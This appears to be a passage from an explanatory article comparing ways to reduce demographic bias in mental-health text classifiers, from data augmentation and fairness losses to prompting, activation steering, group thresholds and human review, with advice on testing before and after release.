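| BioWordVec (medical papers) | 1% | 3% | 0% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| BERT (general text) | 0% | 2% | 0% | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| Clinical BERT (hospital notes) | 1% | 7% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 0% |

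Neutralising helped with alcohol abuse but made every depression classifier worse, probably because of differences in the training data. The alcohol notes included 50 men and only 10 women with the condition, so a classifier could learn to associate "he" with alcohol abuse, and neutralising prevented this. The depression notes had equal numbers of men and women, so a classifier could learn little about gender from them. The word representations still carried gender associations, however, and a classifier trained on neutralised notes had no examples of "she" from which to learn to ignore the word when it appeared in a test note.

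A developer could avoid this by neutralising each new note before classifying it. The two notes in every pair would then be identical, so the flip rate would have to be zero and would not measure other differences between men's and women's notes.

Adding copies of the training texts with gendered words swapped brought the flip rate to 2% or less in all 16 combinations of condition and word representation. F1 rose in nine combinations and fell in seven, by 0.05 at most. But the training copies and the test pairs swapped the same short list of words, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers ignored other clues to gender, such as "prostate".

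Nurses and doctors refer to a patient as "he" or "she" throughout a note, so the gendered words are easy to swap. Sogancioglu and colleagues caution that the method is hard to apply to social-media posts, where clues to the writer's gender appear throughout the text. Swapping "gay" for "straight" in an account of coming out would produce nonsense, and training on many posts altered this way could teach a classifier to disregard real accounts of rejection.

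### Removing uninformative text

Sometimes the bias comes from how much people write about each group. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trained models on records from a children's hospital in Cincinnati to predict which children would be diagnosed with anxiety. The models missed girls more often than boys, by an average of 9 percentage points. Boys' notes were about 500 words longer and more often came from specialist departments.

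Replacing names and pronouns with neutral versions did not help, and the average gap widened slightly. What did help was deleting the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive vocabulary, which cut the gap by 27%. Deleting 20% at random had no consistent effect. The results by age show what lay behind the average:

| Age at diagnosis | Girls missed, before and after | Boys missed, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
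|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37%, 36% | 24%, 34% | 13, 2 |
| 8 | 62%, 42% | 58%, 42% | 4, 0 |
| 10 | 36%, 41% | 28%, 27% | 8, 14 |
| 12 | 36%, 48% | 28%, 39% | 8, 9 |
| 15 | 55%, 43% | 42%, 36% | 13, 7 |

Among five-year-olds, the gap nearly closed because the model missed more boys, while its results for girls barely improved. Among eight-year-olds, the model missed fewer children of both sexes, but false alarms rose from 17% to 35% of girls without a diagnosis and from 14% to 44% of boys without one. Among children aged 10 and 12, the gap grew. The models were only about 61% accurate to begin with, compared with 50% for guessing, so these results are modest evidence for the method. They more strongly support the case that developers should publish each group's error rates along with the gap between them.

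### Generating more examples

When one group has too few examples, developers can create more from the existing ones. *The Role of Gender* (Gierschmann, 2024), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested this with a classifier that detects 21 depression symptoms in sentences from Reddit. It compared replacing words with synonyms, translating sentences into another language and back, and repeating existing sentences. Overall, these methods reduced the gender bias but did not remove it.

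For the symptom "sense of failure", adding 30 sentences by men brought the F1 scores for men and women much closer together, but the false positive rate for men went from a third higher than the rate for women to two thirds lower. Across all symptoms, two of the three methods reduced the F1 for women from 0.71 to about 0.65. Such results can easily reverse, because the dataset contains sentences by only 20 people with depression, and the original gap for "sense of failure" came from about two misclassified sentences.

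Paraphrasing also can't add information missing from the original sentences, so thirty paraphrases of three men's sentences still describe only those three men's experiences. In the Twitter study described earlier, even rebalancing with real people left a large gap between white men and men of colour.

### Penalising unfairness during training

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change what the training procedure rewards. One method, adversarial training, adds a second network that tries to guess the writer's group from the classifier's output or internal values. The training procedure penalises the classifier whenever the second network succeeds:

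total loss = prediction error − λ × second network's error

The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and λ sets how much hiding the group matters compared with predicting correctly.

Adversarial training has two problems in mental health. When one group really has more depression, accurate predictions carry some information about group membership, so a penalty on that information discourages accuracy. Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, note that the method pushes a model towards something like demographic parity, which a perfect classifier fails when base rates differ. The penalty also falls on any phrase that reveals the group, including phrases that describe hardship. "Mom threw me out when I came out" is strong evidence of strain and also reveals a great deal about the writer's identity.

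Ive and colleagues warn that changing the learning algorithm can give poor results when training data are scarce. If the second network fails to guess the group, it may simply have been too weak, so a developer needs to train a new, stronger one afterwards to check.

Other methods penalise unequal errors directly. Junias and colleagues tried two on MentalRoBERTa, using the clinical interviews described earlier. A fairness-regularised loss adds a penalty for the largest difference between any two groups:

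total loss = average error + λ × largest difference in error between groups

A worst-group loss drops the average and trains on whichever group currently has the highest error. The table shows true positive rates and, after the comma, the false positive rates implied by the published balanced accuracies:

| Training | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46%, 4% | 0%, 0% | 71%, 20% |
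| Worst-group loss | 74%, 29% | 88%, 31% | 63%, 33% |
| Fairness-regularised loss | 98%, 85% | 100%, 84% | 98%, 84% |

The fairness-regularised model achieved near-perfect scores on the study's fairness measure by flagging almost everyone, including about 84% of the people who were not depressed. These false positives did not lower its scores because the measure compares only true positive rates.

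The worst-group loss did better but still had drawbacks. It caught many more depressed African American participants, but it also raised their false positive rate from 4% to 29%, so their balanced accuracy hardly changed (0.71 to 0.72). For white participants, balanced accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Hispanic participants gained the most, though only three of them were depressed. Judging from the published precision figures, Junias and colleagues tested the debiased models on a different mix of people, in which about half of the white participants were depressed instead of about a quarter. Some of the change may therefore not be due to the loss.

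### Borrowing group labels from another task

All of these penalties require knowing each writer's group, which most mental-health datasets don't record. To try to get around this, Aguirre and Dredze trained one model on two tasks, such as detecting hate speech and judging the sentiment of tweets, with most of the network shared between them. They applied the fairness penalty only to the task that had group labels and checked whether the other task became fairer too.

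They measured unfairness with a number ε, defined so that for any two groups:

e^(−ε) ≤ (rate in one group ÷ rate in the other) ≤ e^ε

ε compares groups on the rates used in equalized odds, and it is 0 when those rates are identical. On hate speech, ε fell from 1.58 to 0.80, so the largest ratio between groups fell from about 4.9 to 2.2, while F1 dropped by only 0.9 points. Applying the penalty directly to the hate-speech task, with its own group labels, did not reduce ε, which was 1.63. On the task of assigning diagnoses from hospital notes, ε fell from 0.28 to 0.21.

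The penalty does not account for all of the improvement. In predicting deaths in hospital, ε fell from 0.25 to 0.19 with the penalty, but to 0.17 when the researchers trained on both tasks without it. The choice of second task also mattered. Predictions of tweet sentiment became fairer when trained alongside four other tasks but hardly changed alongside hospital diagnoses, perhaps because the model did poorly on that task.

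Applied to mental health, the method would pair a large Reddit dataset that has no group labels with a smaller one whose participants have stated their race or gender. Aguirre and Dredze did not test this, and none of their tasks involved detecting mental illness from a person's own writing. They also used group labels on the target task to choose the fairest version of each model, so the method reduces the need for such labels but does not eliminate it.

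They compared their approach with BLIND, which uses no group labels. BLIND trains a second model to predict when the classifier will be right, and gives less weight to examples where success is easy to predict, on the theory that these successes come from shortcuts. It reduced ε from 1.58 to 1.15 for hate speech but raised it from 0.95 to 1.16 for the sentiment of online reviews. Without group labels, a developer couldn't tell whether BLIND had reduced or raised ε.

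### Restricting a model to symptoms

Another approach limits what information the classifier can use. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) built a two-stage model. Nine symptom detectors, one for each item of the PHQ-9, score how likely each post is to express their symptom. A second model then predicts whether the writer is depressed, and in the strictest version its only inputs are those nine scores. Without the words as input, it can't learn directly that "askreddit" or "gay" predicts the label.

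To train the detectors, the researchers searched mental-health forums for phrases such as "can't sleep". They discarded posts in which the writer denied having the symptom, imagined it or described someone else's. They also made negative examples by changing "I" to "she", which trains a detector to distinguish a writer's own insomnia from another person's.

They trained and tested on three Reddit datasets built in different ways. Each cell gives the AUC of an ordinary BERT model and then of the model restricted to nine scores:

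| Trained on | Tested on r/depression v. r/AskReddit | Tested on RSDD | Tested on eRisk2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/depression v. r/AskReddit | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.66, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| RSDD | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.80 |
| eRisk2018 | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.87 |

BERT always outperformed the restricted model on the dataset they were trained on. On a new dataset, the restricted model did better in three cases, the same in two and worse in one. Its largest gain came after training to distinguish r/depression posts from r/AskReddit posts, where the shortcut was crudest.

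A further experiment shows that one unconstrained score can be enough for a model to learn a shortcut. The researchers added a tenth score that could represent anything useful for the prediction. Trained to distinguish r/depression posts from r/AskReddit posts, this version reached 0.95 on its own dataset but only 0.59 on RSDD, worse than BERT.

Nguyen and colleagues compared datasets, not demographic groups, so whether the restriction makes a classifier fairer remains untested. There is reason to expect some benefit, since a neutral mention of being an immigrant matches no item on the PHQ-9. But bias could still enter through the detectors, which were trained on support-forum posts, where identity terms are common. Their search phrases may also miss the ways speakers of some dialects describe low mood.

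Gierschmann's results give that doubt some support, because the classifier also looked for symptoms and was still biased. In the version tested on every part of the dataset in turn, the false positive rate was 2.7 times as high for men's sentences as for women's. The sample is tiny, but the result is enough to show that a symptom-based model can't be assumed to be fair.

The restriction also discards information. "My parents threw me out because I'm gay" contains no PHQ-9 symptom, so this event may never reach the second model. The restriction is acceptable for a severity rating, which concerns only symptoms, but a poor choice for a system that forecasts risk or selects replies. A developer could send such events to a counsellor separately, without changing the severity score. The nine scores also don't measure severity themselves, because they estimate whether a symptom is present, while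 the PHQ-9 measures how often it occurred.

### Asking the model to be fair

Users of large language models often can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried four additions on three of the datasets from their 60-version experiment:

- telling the model to ignore demographic information
- asking how the answer would change if the writer belonged to another group
- asking the model to answer as a person with a particular background
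- asking the model to check its answer for bias and adjust it

The last instruction did best in every case. It lowered GPT-4's equalized-odds score on stress posts from 38.2% to 31.6%, and F1 rose slightly, from 78.1% to 78.7%. Across three models and three datasets, the score fell by 4 to 8 points, which left 82% to 92% of the original disparity in place. These models are old, and a current one may follow such instructions better.

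In this experiment, the prompt stated the writer's identity, which a developer could leave out. The experiment did not test the harder case of a post in which the writer mentions being Black.

Junias and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a list of verbal signs of depression and, in one version, added instructions to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes. With one worked example in the prompt, the gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 7 points to 3. The study included 19 depressed men, so this drop amounts to about one person. The gap in false positive rates barely changed, and no prompt consistently reduced the differences by race.

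The list of signs may even have worked against that goal. It included frequent use of "I", which in Rai and colleagues' study was a sign of depression only among white users. Instructions based on clinical research can have the same gaps as that research.

### Steering a model's internal values

Activation steering changes the model's internal computation without retraining it. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, ran a model on pairs of records that differed in the person's race and recorded the internal values at one layer. The difference between the two sets of values gives a direction that roughly represents race. They then shifted the values along that direction during each new prediction:

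new values = old values + α × direction

where α sets the strength of the correction. They measured the average change in predicted probability when a person's race changed.

The correction reduced this effect of race by 2 to 15 percentage points in seven of eight tests. The largest reduction lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. In the eighth test, the effect grew by 16.5 points at the chosen strength, although a weaker correction had reduced it. Flipping only race in the record reduced the effect more than also letting a language model adjust related facts, but it usually lowered accuracy more.

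The records were tables of facts about urinary infections in children and about criminal defendants, so these figures don't show how well steering would work on a post about depression. The method is at least plausible for text, since Ahsan and colleagues used a similar intervention in reverse to change predictions of depression from hospital notes. But a direction that represents race in a language model might also help the model interpret a story about racism, so a developer would need to check that the model still responds to such stories before using steering on posts.

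### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues also proposed correcting a finished classifier by giving each group its own threshold. This needs only the model's scores, not access to its workings. Junias and colleagues mention research on tabular data in which adjusting thresholds improved fairness while preserving predictive performance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one threshold identifies 80% of depressed white writers and 50% of depressed Black writers, with a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. Lowering the threshold for Black writers until the system identifies 80% of those who are depressed might raise their false positive rate to 35%. Among 1,000 Black writers, 100 of them depressed, the system would find 30 more who are depressed and wrongly flag 225 more who are not. That may be worthwhile if a flag leads to an optional message with a helpline number,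 but if it leads to a police visit, most of the harm from the classifier's errors would fall on Black writers, for whom it already works poorly.

Changing the threshold trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse, without making the scores more informative. Where the text evidence is as weak as it was for Black Facebook users, any threshold will produce a high rate of at least one of these errors.

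Thresholds by group also require knowing each person's group at the time of prediction. Asking people may put them off or put them at risk, and guessing from their posts repeats the problems described earlier. Two people who write identical posts could be treated differently because of their race, which many would consider discrimination and some laws may forbid. The thresholds may also be unreliable for small groups. If a threshold catches seven of nine depressed people in a test, the true detection rate could be from about 40% to 97%.

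### Putting a person in the loop

Human review can turn an automatic decision into a suggestion, and it works best against false positives. In the PHQ-9 example at the start, a clinician who interviewed the 103 flagged patients could clear the 67 who did not have major depression, but would not see the five whom the questionnaire missed. If a classifier's bias is that it misses depressed men, reviewing only the patients it flags does not reduce that bias.

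Reviewers can also make more errors about one group than another, as most of the people who labelled the anorexia tweets did. They may defer to the classifier's score if they see it before reading the post, so showing the post first is safer.

Reading a sample of unflagged posts would reveal some missed cases, but a random sample is inefficient. With 10,000 writers, a base rate of 1% and the error rates of the PHQ-9 example, 12 of the 8,724 unflagged writers would be ill. A random sample of 500 would include fewer than one on average. Reviewers will find more by reading mostly posts that score just below the threshold, along with a smaller random sample to catch cases that the classifier scores very low.

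### How the remedies compare

None of these experiments measured whether distress connected with identity could still be detected after the intervention, so the last column below is a judgement based on how each method works. The closest evidence comes from the clinician-written prompt for chatbots, which reduced unsupported explanations but also made the models engage less with identity.

| Remedy | Does the bias fall? | Does detection of illness survive? | Does identity-related distress stay visible? |
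|---|---|---|---|
| Adding neutral examples | Yes for toxicity | Yes for toxicity | Probably, if real accounts of hardship stay in the data |
| Adding gender-swapped copies | Nearly eliminated flips in clinical notes | Mostly | Probably for gender; doubtful for accounts of coming out |
| Neutralising words | Sometimes; can backfire | Mostly | No, if it deletes the identity from the account |
| Adversarial training | Depends on the strength of the second network | At risk when base rates differ | At risk |
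| Worst-group loss | Partly | Mixed, with more false alarms | Probably |
| Fairness-regularised loss | On paper | No | Hard to say when nearly everyone is flagged |
| Penalty on a related task | Yes in most tests, none on mental-health posts | Mostly | Unknown |
| Restricting to PHQ-9 symptoms | Untested | Worse on familiar data, often better on new data | Symptoms yes, causes no |
| Fairness prompts | Slightly | Yes | At risk if the prompt says to ignore identity |
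| Activation steering | Usually, on tabular data | Costs up to 5.5 points of accuracy | Unknown |
| Separate thresholds | Yes, for the chosen error rate | Yes, at the price of other errors | Unchanged |
| Human review | Only among the cases people see | Can improve | Yes, with time to read the post |

Better data is the best starting point for a developer building a new classifier. This means clinical or questionnaire labels, writers who have stated their own group, and neutral first-person mentions of identity from both well and ill people. None of the other methods can make up for labels that measure the wrong thing. If the output is a severity score, restricting the model to symptoms fits the task, though its effect on fairness is unproven. Where swapping identity terms leaves the text natural, adding the swapped copies to the training data takes little extra work.

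A developer who can only prompt a trained model has less effective ways to reduce bias. Defining the severity levels and leaving out demographic labels are sensible first steps, but a developer who tells the model to be fair still needs to test its predictions for bias.

### What to test before release

Before applying a remedy, the developer should write down what the system predicts, what happens after a flag, and whether group membership is meant to affect the result. Otherwise, the developer can too easily pick whichever fairness measure improved afterward.

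Edited posts can then test all three requirements together. Take a post about two weeks of tiredness and low mood, and add one sentence at a time:

| Added sentence | Severity rating should | Probability of depression should |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm gay." | stay the same | stay the same, unless the developer has justified using a measured base rate |
| "I'm left-handed." | stay the same | stay the same |
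| "Kids at school keep shoving me." | stay the same | stay the same or rise |
| "Kids at school keep shoving me because I'm gay." | stay the same | rise at least as much as for the shoving alone |
| "I was diagnosed with depression in 2015." | stay the same | stay the same or rise |
| "I've hardly eaten for two weeks." | rise | rise |

A model that ignores everything would pass the first two rows but fail the last, and a model that discards any sentence containing "gay" would fail the fourth. The developer should test many posts, including borderline ones, with several wordings of each sentence, and report the signed shift and the noise floor.

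Testing on edited posts can't replace testing on data from real writers. The developer also needs each group's true and false positive rates before and after the remedy, at the threshold the system will use, with the number of people behind each rate. These rates show when a gap has closed because one group's results got worse. They must come from people whose data the developer didn't use to choose λ, α or the thresholds.

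A study needs roughly 290 ill people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 70%. If 7% of people are ill, that means recruiting over 4,000 people per group or oversampling people known to be ill. A developer who can't do either should report that the groups are untested, not that no bias was found.

### What to watch after release

The people who use a system will differ from those in the test, and the model may change. A company should rerun the same edited posts whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the settings. If it uses another company's hosted model, it should also rerun them on a schedule, because that company may update the model at any time.

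Flag rates by group are worth tracking where users have volunteered their identity, but they reveal little about bias on their own. Flags among immigrants could rise because the classifier has developed a new bias or because new immigration raids are making people ill. Clinically assessing a sample of users, including people the system did not flag, can help distinguish between these causes.

The developer should also track how many flagged people accepted help, how many received an unwanted visit, and whether any alert revealed someone's identity to family or school. People need a simple way to report a wrong flag and have it removed from their record. Before launch, the developer should decide which results would make it switch off automatic alerts, because that decision is much harder once schools or clinics depend on them.
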